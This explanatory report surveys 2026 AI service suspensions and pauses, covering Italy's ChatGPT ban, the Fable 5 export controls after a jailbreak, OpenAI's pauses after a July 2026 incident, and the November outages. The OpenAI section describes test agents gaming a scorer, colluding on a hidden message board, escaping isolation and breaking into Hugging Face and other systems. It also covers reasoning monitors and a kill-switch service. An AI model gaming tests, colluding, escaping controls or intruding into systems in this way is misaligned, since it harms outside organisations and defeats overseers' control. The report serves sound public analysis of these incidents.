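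Besides the bug, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not properly told people what it did with their data, had shown no legal basis for training its models on it, and did not check whether users were children. On 11 April the Garante set out what OpenAI would have to do before ChatGPT could return. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reported that OpenAI's changes included making its privacy policy easier to find and giving Europeans a form for refusing the use of their data in training. OpenAI also began asking Italian users to confirm their age, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

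None of these measures changed the model itself. The hardest complaint to resolve was that OpenAI had already trained its models on personal data without a proper legal basis, which no new form could undo. The Garante let the service resume while it continued to investigate. During the ban, Italians could still use Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. It held that the company had failed to report the data breach, identify a legal basis before training, inform users properly, check ages and run the publicity campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023. The Rome court that heard OpenAI's appeal suspended the fine in March 2025 in return for a guarantee of the full sum, and annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

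The judge ruled only on which country's regulator could impose the fine, not on whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under European Union rules, a company whose only European base is in one member state answers mainly to the regulator there. The Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, and the judge held that the Garante should have passed its case to Ireland at that point. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) wrongly reported that the ruling overturned the substance of the Garante's decision.

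The ruling restricts Italy's power to punish OpenAI more than its power to take ChatGPT offline. The judge noted that any national authority in the EU can still take provisional measures when it urgently needs to protect people's rights. These measures can last at most three months. Italy could therefore probably repeat its 2023 ban, but it would need support from other European regulators to keep ChatGPT offline permanently.

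### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests that might help an attacker. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of getting round such safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

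At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He told the company to obtain a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever located, and threatened civil and criminal penalties (The Straits Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the demand covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Willison (2026), who was running a script that tried the model about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 that evening.

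Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, although Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government is still mostly responsible for the shutdown, because Anthropic could not have obeyed immediately in any other way. Customers kept access to all of Anthropic's other models, and the error message that ended Willison's test recommended Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

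News agencies differed on Lutnick's reason for the restrictions. Reuters, in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reported that he warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could get hold of the models. Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, wrote that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both could be right, because the export rule he seems to have used lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement by informing a single company of that risk, and Lutnick could have named the risk without offering evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said his letter did not give specific details of the concern.

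In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked him for the evidence on 18 June. They also asked whether the department had given public notice and consulted other agencies, as the law requires before it designates an emerging technology for control, and whether freely available models had the same abilities as Fable 5.

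In Anthropic's tests of that last point, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, foreign spies could still use other models to get everything in the Amazon findings, despite the order. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

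The government complained partly about Anthropic's behaviour. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, cited a senior official who blamed the company's reaction to the concerns about Fable 5. Anthropic and the government were already on bad terms. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by putting it on a national security blacklist. A company on better terms with the administration might have got a warning first.

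On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again but kept Fable 5 restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. The controls lasted 18 days, and customers were without Fable 5 for slightly longer.

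By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. The company claims that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but that it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models that matter for national security, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and staff for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a statement in which Lutnick referred only to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. It is therefore unclear whether the classifier or the promises mattered more.

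### Why only Cruise stayed away

All three companies quickly fixed much of what the authorities had complained about. Cruise had new collision software within about two months of the accident, but this was not enough for it to resume carrying passengers in 2024.

One difference is that officials could check the repairs to ChatGPT and Claude Fable 5 more easily than Cruise's. The Garante could look at OpenAI's new forms, and government researchers could try Amazon's technique on the new classifier. The DMV had no comparable test for whether a car would cope with another unusual accident, so it had to rely partly on what Cruise told it, even though Cruise had just given it good reason to distrust the company.

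Money probably mattered more. Cruise had one product, and its owner had to cover the losses while that product was off the road. OpenAI lost one national market out of many. Anthropic lost its newest models but kept selling its older ones. Investors valued it at more than $900 billion at the time, according to The Straits Times, so it could survive a few weeks without Fable 5.

The authorities also had different reasons to want the services back. San Francisco could manage without Cruise because it had Waymo, buses and ordinary taxis. But Lutnick presented the return of Fable 5 as a way to "strengthen America's leadership in AI". A government that sees AI this way will not want to keep one of its best models off the market for long, unless the danger is much clearer than it was in June.

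The Fable 5 suspension shows that American officials can act quickly even without a licensing law for AI. Lutnick used export law to create a licence requirement for one company's models, and Anthropic obeyed in under five hours without going to court. He could presumably send the same letter to every American developer. Anthropic warned in its statement of 12 June that applying his standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Older models would stay on sale, as Opus 4.8 did throughout the suspension.

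## OpenAI's training pauses after the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

OpenAI twice stopped training its newest models in the summer and autumn of 2026 because of what its own models had done. No government had ordered the pauses, whereas Cruise, ChatGPT and Claude Fable 5 went out of service because officials intervened. The pauses are the clearest case so far of AI behaviour halting AI development, but OpenAI kept selling its products throughout.

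### The attack

OpenAI measures the hacking skills of new models to decide which safeguards they need. One of its tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. In July 2026 OpenAI ran the test on several models, with weaker safeguards than the versions its customers use. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but the isolation failed. Agents exchanged messages, got online, and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets.

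Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

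Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated what the agents had done and why. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the report that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

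Within four hours the agents had found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read a published description of ExploitGym, and they warned the others that the automatic scorer might reject a flag obtained by cheating. The investigators could look for motives in the reasoning that models write out before they act. The most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so the attack did not raise their scores.

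Researchers call this misalignment, meaning that a system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The aim here was fairly minor, and none of the motives Greenblatt lists is a wish to harm Hugging Face. He also found that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Some agents refused to take part and called the intrusion "clearly unethical". One agent wrote that it should not harm real systems, but went ahead after another posted "GO".

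The evidence on motive is fairly good. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July, and METR took no payment from OpenAI. However, a model's written reasoning can leave out some of what drives its behaviour. The investigators did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards or repairs were adequate, so the evidence on those points comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop. In late May, one of its teams noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 4 July, heavy agent activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired it within days and resumed testing, because the people in charge of the repair did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly described this as a failure to act on several warnings.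 OpenAI was already using automatic monitors to read the models' written reasoning in many of its training runs, but had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that its late-August monitoring, which it had improved with hindsight from the attack, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into outside organisations, three in all, during badly configured tests. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

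### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI began shutting down the ExploitGym runs on 19 July and then locked away the research model's weights. It also paused reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It announced on 18 August that this pause had lasted two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed paused longer, and OpenAI later said that run restarted on 28 August.

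The main stoppages of 2026 were:

| Developer | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |
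| OpenAI | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in late September |
| Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI's second pause followed a much smaller incident. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error during training to gain limited internet access. This time a monitoring model detected the access, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

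OpenAI named the research model's escape as the cause of the pause. An earlier Associated Press report, carried as AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), gave a different impression. It noted that the pause became public on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. But OpenAI counts 11 days from the start of the pause to the restart on 1 October, so the pause must have begun around 20 September, before that disclosure.

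Two news agencies reported the restart date, both relying on OpenAI's statement of 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference", meaning its own use of the models. Before restarting, OpenAI told teams of agents to try to escape from its research environments, and some reached the live internet. The company fixed the flaws they had found and cut off internet access for the models in training.

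Outsiders have not checked all of this work. The day before OpenAI's statement, METR and Redwood reported several more weaknesses they had found in its internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) noted that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

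OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, and in November it described a system that makes this easier. Every research job now needs permission from a central service, Control Room, before a model can produce output. Staff or a monitoring model can withdraw that permission, which stops the job within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, frontier research jobs stop until it is working again.

Of the OpenAI decisions in the table, only the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra kept a finished product from customers. OpenAI dropped the launch on the eve of its developer conference because the model had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Nobody lost a service they were already using, so this was not a withdrawal.

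### What carried on

OpenAI said the July attack did not affect customer data or the availability of its products. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer products and other research continued during the first pause.

OpenAI even released a more capable model between its two pauses. It had decided on 7 August that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities, so it monitored all internal use of Astra with tools, as well as its training and tests. Astra began reaching customers on 3 September, six days after the largest training run restarted and about seven weeks after the attack.

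OpenAI could defend keeping its products on sale because ChatGPT runs with instructions and controls that the company had left out of the July tests. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual setup, the model's tendency to break into the surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100. This figure comes from OpenAI and covers a single test, and even the reduced rate could be a problem in a product with hundreds of millions of users. Still, the result is a reason to treat a research model's misbehaviour differently from a fault in ChatGPT.

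The direct costs look small. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the cost of the delays, which OpenAI described only as "great". The new monitoring may matter more in the long run than the two-week pause, because it adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for parts of training, and OpenAI will pay for it every time it trains a model.

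### The call to pace development

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers across the industry "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". One of his two reasons was that AI had begun to help build its successors, which could make progress too fast for anyone to supervise. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

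*Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) describes three steps that Amodei proposed. Each developer would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, developers in democratic countries would coordinate with one another, and governments would then seek wider global cooperation. Amodei did not ask anyone to stop, and Anthropic committed only to the first step.

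Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

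OpenAI had done nearly the reverse in August, when it paused training but kept selling its models. Holding back capabilities from products would protect the public from a dangerous product, but it would not have prevented the July attack, because the model responsible was never for sale.

After meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in late September, President Trump agreed to share information about AI dangers but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said the country was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead.

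Some critics doubted that the developers should set the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei could be sincere and still be the wrong person to decide when his own company has slowed down enough.

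In an open letter quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies urged the United States to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a common ceiling for how advanced their models can be and stay below it until they can monitor them better. No company has agreed to a ceiling. Measuring how far a model has advanced is difficult. Pachocki suggested perplexity as one measure, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next piece of text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new abilities could appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which. But developers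 use different data, so their scores are hard to compare, and reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without changing the score from its earlier training. He therefore wants to combine several measures.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to guard against misalignment, and that no incident had caused the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

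The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety and security, and more than 100 other staff will follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei admits that these will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) pointed out that this is well short of the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends as a rule for everyone, and attributed the gap to investors and competition. Anthropic has also held back the general release of some new frontier models.

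Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in an October filing for investors, before its shares went on sale. Lying in such a filing carries legal risks, so the delay is probably real. But it held up little of what Anthropic was selling. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

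The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives Anthropic some credit but considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate" while it keeps racing towards AI far more capable than people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued more publicly for a slowdown than any other chief executive, but he rejects a halt. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he considers halting progress "infeasible and undesirable".

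### How much the attack changed

OpenAI's conduct after July supports the view that developers stop when their systems misbehave. In July the company repaired a crashed service and carried on testing. In September it stopped training and internal use of its most capable models over an incident that did far less harm, and it then gave up a product launch. No regulator made it do so. OpenAI's threshold for a pause seems to have fallen a long way in two months.

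The other reading is that a serious incident changed very little. OpenAI's two training pauses total 25 days, and the company launched Astra between them. It chose when to begin the pauses and decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Twenty-five days is a short time if, as one of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the attack was "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

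The first reading is right about training and the second about deployment. A developer that pauses training loses time and may leave chips idle, but it keeps its customers and the revenue from its existing models. If it takes a product off sale, users switch to a rival the same day. That difference would exist even if every executive in the industry were as worried as Amodei says he is.

The attack also shows that a fault shared across the industry does not have to make many companies withdraw their models. METR's 44 incidents involved agents from several major developers, and training that rewards results can teach any of them to cheat. That is close to the kind of fault that could, in principle, force every company to withdraw its models at once. It has not done so, partly because the worst behaviour happened in tests with weakened safeguards and partly because the damage outside the companies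 was slight. If agents that customers were paying for had broken into Hugging Face, pausing the training of the next model would not have been enough, and OpenAI would have had to decide whether to withdraw the one on sale.

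## The US outages of November 2026 and the difficulty of blaming AI

OpenAI could trace the July attack to its own agents because it had records of what they did. In November 2026 several large American computer systems failed within a week. A member of President Trump's cabinet suggested that AI was responsible, but no investigation has found that it was. An accident can turn people against AI only if they believe AI caused it, and these outages suggest that the cause can be hard to establish.

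### Six failures in six days

| Date | What failed | Cause the operator gave |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365, including Outlook email, for almost 24 hours | A software defect dating from July |
| 13 November | The air traffic control network; no departures for over four and a half hours | A bad equipment installation |
| 16 November | Transactions at JPMorgan Chase, with delays at other banks | A software bug |
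| 16 November | United Airlines' internal applications | No detailed explanation |
| 17 November | A National Security Agency (NSA) network for classified messages | Routine maintenance |
| 17 November | Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay | An internal update |

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the fullest account, places the defect in the company's gateway servers, which pass traffic between users and services such as email. Under heavy load, tasks queued for the same resource until the server stopped responding. The faulty change had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reported that Microsoft had tested the change mostly on weaker machines, where the fault was milder.

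On 12 November, nearly 14 per cent of the gateway capacity was out of service, and traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings program, had just moved onto the gateways that handled email. When North American use peaked, servers began to freeze. An automatic system sent their traffic to the remaining servers, which froze too, and the overload spread to other continents. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reported problems in more than 70 countries. British hospitals cancelled some operations, and the outage also affected OpenAI and Anthropic.

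The next day's failure began at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, relies on a communications network operated by a contractor, L3Harris. In FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, says a technician had tried to install a new device at the site in October and given up. The technician came back on 13 November, not knowing that the fibre-optic line he was connecting had a fault, and "ultimately forced it through". The device then flooded the network with messages over a backup copper line.

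Older equipment received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable. The problem affected 17 of the 22 regional control centres, and the FAA stopped all departures. About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* gives the FAA's count of 12,462 cancelled flights that day, though the stop did not cause all of them.

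The other organisations gave much shorter explanations. JPMorgan Chase told Townhall (2026), a conservative news site, that its bug had affected other banks only when they processed transactions with Chase. According to Semblen's *String of US Tech Outages Hits Airlines, Banks*, which compares press reports, the NSA blamed scheduled maintenance, while Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed software patches. Staff had installed the patches after someone found a vulnerability in PHP, a programming language widely used for websites. The two explanations differ slightly but are compatible, since installing patches is maintenance.

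### Mullin's theory

Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, refused to rule out AI as a cause on the evening of the ground stop. Three days later he told Fox News that "one guy that's very smart with tech" had blamed "SI", or super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. According to this person, AI programs that write and repair code were changing older systems, and each repair forced further changes elsewhere until the systems could not keep up. Mullin said the idea "kind of makes sense to me". He would not name his source but said it was not Elon Musk.

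In the same interview, Mullin said that his department's cybersecurity agency considered the outages "all individually unrelated", according to IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026). He was 98 per cent certain that they were not cyberattacks, but did not explain the figure. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) noted that he did not identify an AI program or offer technical evidence that one was involved.

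People did have some reason to suspect AI. On 10 November, three days before the ground stop, the FAA had extended an AI tool called SMART to the whole country. SMART combines weather forecasts, flight schedules and other data to predict congestion, and specialists pass its recommendations to air traffic controllers. NewsChannel 5's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* reported that House Democrats had asked for an audit of the tool in October. Townhall wrote that the timing made Mullin's theory "especially convincing".

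The timing is weak evidence that AI was to blame. SMART advises people about routes, and both its maker and senior transport officials denied that it had any part in the failure. The day after the stop, Bedford said investigators had found no evidence of anything related to AI (Iseminger, 2026, *FAA Ground Stop 2026 Cause*). He later testified that a technician had forced through an installation, which leaves no obvious role for self-repairing code. The FAA's systems have also failed before without AI. In January 2023, contract workers accidentally deleted files from a database of safety notices, which stopped departures for about 90 minutes (Schaper, 2023, *Grounded flights were the result of employees deleting critical files, FAA says*).

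Microsoft likewise attributed its outage to "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI". The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said there was "zero evidence" that the Microsoft, FAA and banking failures were related to one another or to hackers. Senator Josh Hawley was more skeptical, saying that if it was all coincidence, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world".

Outside experts were divided. Those interviewed for Fox 5 Atlanta's *FAA ground stop, bank outages spark concern despite White House denial* doubted that rogue AI was to blame, but they found the run of failures very odd. Rajiv Garg, a business professor at Emory University, acknowledged that no public evidence linked the outages, but he suspected a common cause, possibly careless use of AI. He thought that so many bad patches in one week was close to impossible. Nikesh Arora, who runs Palo Alto Networks,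 a company that sells protection against cyberattacks, also didn't believe the outages were a coincidence. He wrote that AI was making it easier for hackers to attack many customers.

Five large outages within five days are less surprising if large outages are common. If they happen at random 20 times a year, such a run should occur about once in 250 years. At 50 a year, it should occur about once every four years. People also notice smaller failures after a big one. A maintenance problem at the NSA would hardly have led the news in an ordinary week, so people were probably counting smaller failures as "large outages" as the week went on. Hawley and Garg were right that the run was unusual, but it was much more likely than they suggested.

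AI might have contributed indirectly. The cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth argued that AI lets attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster than software makers can fix them. Operators would then have to install patches in a hurry, and some of those patches would break things. Clayton's account of the NSA outage fits this pattern, although he did not say that AI had found the PHP vulnerability. The two biggest failures don't fit it, because Microsoft had rolled out its faulty change over several weeks and L3Harris was replacing a copper line due to be discontinued.

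### One fault, many victims

Even if the November outages were unrelated, each of the biggest ones was a correlated failure, in which many organisations lose service together because they depend on the same thing. Suppose 100 hospitals each run different software, and each system has a 1 per cent chance of failing on any given day. On an average day one hospital loses its system and the others can take its patients. If all 100 run the same software and a fault hits every copy, the average number of failures stays the same, but all the hospitals go down together on one day in 100.

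The best-known case was caused by a faulty update, with no AI or attack involved. CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes a program called Falcon that runs deep inside the Windows operating system and detects malicious software. On 19 July 2024 the company sent its customers a small file of new detection rules. One rule used 21 inputs, but the part of Falcon that supplied them had only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon had never tried to read it. The new rule made Falcon check that input, which caused it to read a part of memory it should not have accessed and crash Windows.

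CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1 per cent of the total, by Microsoft's estimate. But the affected customers included airlines, banks, hospitals and broadcasters. Many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, and staff had to delete the file by hand, one computer at a time. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

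Companies kept using security software, even CrowdStrike's. The company reported keeping about 97 per cent of its subscription revenue in the following quarter. Its customers still needed protection from hackers, and it could show them exactly what had gone wrong.

AI could fail in the same way. Thousands of businesses build products on a few frontier models, so a faulty update to one model could disrupt many businesses at once. Some could switch to a rival's model within hours, but others would have to manage without one until the fault was fixed, as British doctors did with paper records when Microsoft 365 went down.

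### What it takes to prove a cause

Investigators need logs, which are automatic records of what a system did and when. They also want to know what changed before the failure and to reproduce the failure under controlled conditions. In the CrowdStrike case they had all of this within hours. Windows machines that loaded the file crashed, while Macs and computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes did not. Engineers could crash a test machine by giving it the same file.

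The cause of the ground stop has been harder to settle, even though an FAA employee helped identify the Arkansas site within hours. L3Harris (2026) blames "an incompatibility between two different types of network routers", the devices that direct traffic in a network. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns Juniper, the maker of the newly installed device, says the device worked as configured. Cisco, which made the older routers, concluded that L3Harris had put Juniper devices with a certain broadcasting feature in the wrong part of the network and had been slow to notice the trouble. The Wall Street Journal saw a copy of Cisco's report and described it in *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*.

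Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy and L3Harris also disagree about access to the logs. Duffy told a Senate hearing on 2 December, "I can't get the logs because they own it," according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026). L3Harris replied that FAA officials had been able to see them at its headquarters since 14 November, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate the company.

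Everyone in this dispute has money at stake. L3Harris billed the FAA $950 million in the last fiscal year, Cisco and HPE sell routers, and Duffy wants $50 billion from Congress to modernise air traffic control. But they all attribute the failure to equipment and its installation, and none blames AI.

An AI agent would be harder to investigate than a router. A language model can respond differently to the same request, so running the agent again might not reproduce its mistake. If the agent had used an employee's account, the logs might show only the employee's name. Code written by a model looks like any other code once an engineer has approved it.

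AI could therefore cause a failure and not be blamed for it, even if nobody lied. Chase's explanation, "a software bug", would still be true if a model had written the faulty line, though nothing suggests one did. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, estimated in 2025 that software had written 20 to 30 per cent of the code in some of the company's projects. Microsoft says AI tools did not cause its outage. Nothing contradicts this, but outsiders can't check who or what wrote the July change, and Microsoft has an interest in the answer because it sells AI tools.

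Even the operator may struggle to work out what happened. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports that a Microsoft executive described the response to the November outage as a "fog of war", with diagnostic data scattered across several tracking systems.

People could also blame AI for a failure it didn't cause. Companies now change their AI tools so often that there will nearly always be a recent change to blame, as there was with SMART. Few people can judge a theory as vague as Mullin's, and a contractor might rather blame an unpredictable machine than its own technician. If nobody had found the Arkansas device, people might still suspect SMART.

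Officials can act before they have proof. The FAA switched off the broadcasting feature on about 60 similar devices within two days of the ground stop, while it was still looking for the root cause. Lutnick restricted Claude Fable 5 in June without making his evidence public. After a deadlier failure, a government might well suspend an AI system on suspicion alone. Keeping it suspended for years would be harder, because the reason for the suspension would be gone if investigators later traced the failure to a router.

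If anything, Microsoft's outage has led the company to plan more use of AI. It wants to resolve future incidents within an hour and plans to have AI agents help its engineers analyse the data.

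## An attack on banks, power or health made with AI

The outages of November 2026 looked like a mild version of the disaster AI companies are preparing for, though they probably had nothing to do with AI. In October, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. They expect a large cyberattack that cuts people off from their money, the internet, or even power and water, according to Ya Libnan's reprint of the report, *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months, or between April and October 2027.

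OpenAI confirmed that its teams rehearse a range of scenarios, but a spokesperson told Axios that these "are not treated as inevitable". Rehearsals are weak evidence that a disaster is coming, because careful organisations also rehearse for disasters that never happen. The insiders' forecast is better evidence, though Axios did not name the insiders.

Amodei warned in September that a swarm of AI agents could hijack the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called this "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*. Even if Notch is right about the swarm, a serious attack on banks or power could still come in 2027, because an attacker doesn't need to hijack the whole internet to do terrible damage.

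Axios asked more than 50 leaders in government, business, AI and cybersecurity about AI-enabled attacks in November, and the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos summarised their answers. The leaders expected almost constant attacks over the next 18 months. In their good scenario, people would occasionally lose access to their bank, or flights would stop for a day. The hedge fund Bridgewater said it was managing money assuming a one in three chance that an attack would destabilise the economy within a year.

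### How an attack would unfold

An attacker first gets into one computer, for example with a stolen password or through a program that its owner has not updated. From there he moves to others, gaining the permissions of more and more senior users, until he reaches the systems that run the service. A thief can then copy data and leave, but someone who wants to stop the service has to shut down or corrupt those systems. The victim will take much longer to recover if the attacker has also ruined the backups. Leon Panetta, a former American defence secretary, fears that AI will help enemies do both.

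So far, AI has changed the speed and cost of attacks more than their methods. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. It found that the attacks exploited old weaknesses and gave attackers no abilities that ordinary hackers lacked, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. But they were faster, cheaper and more persistent, which matters for the many organisations that have stayed safe only because nobody had the time to attack them.

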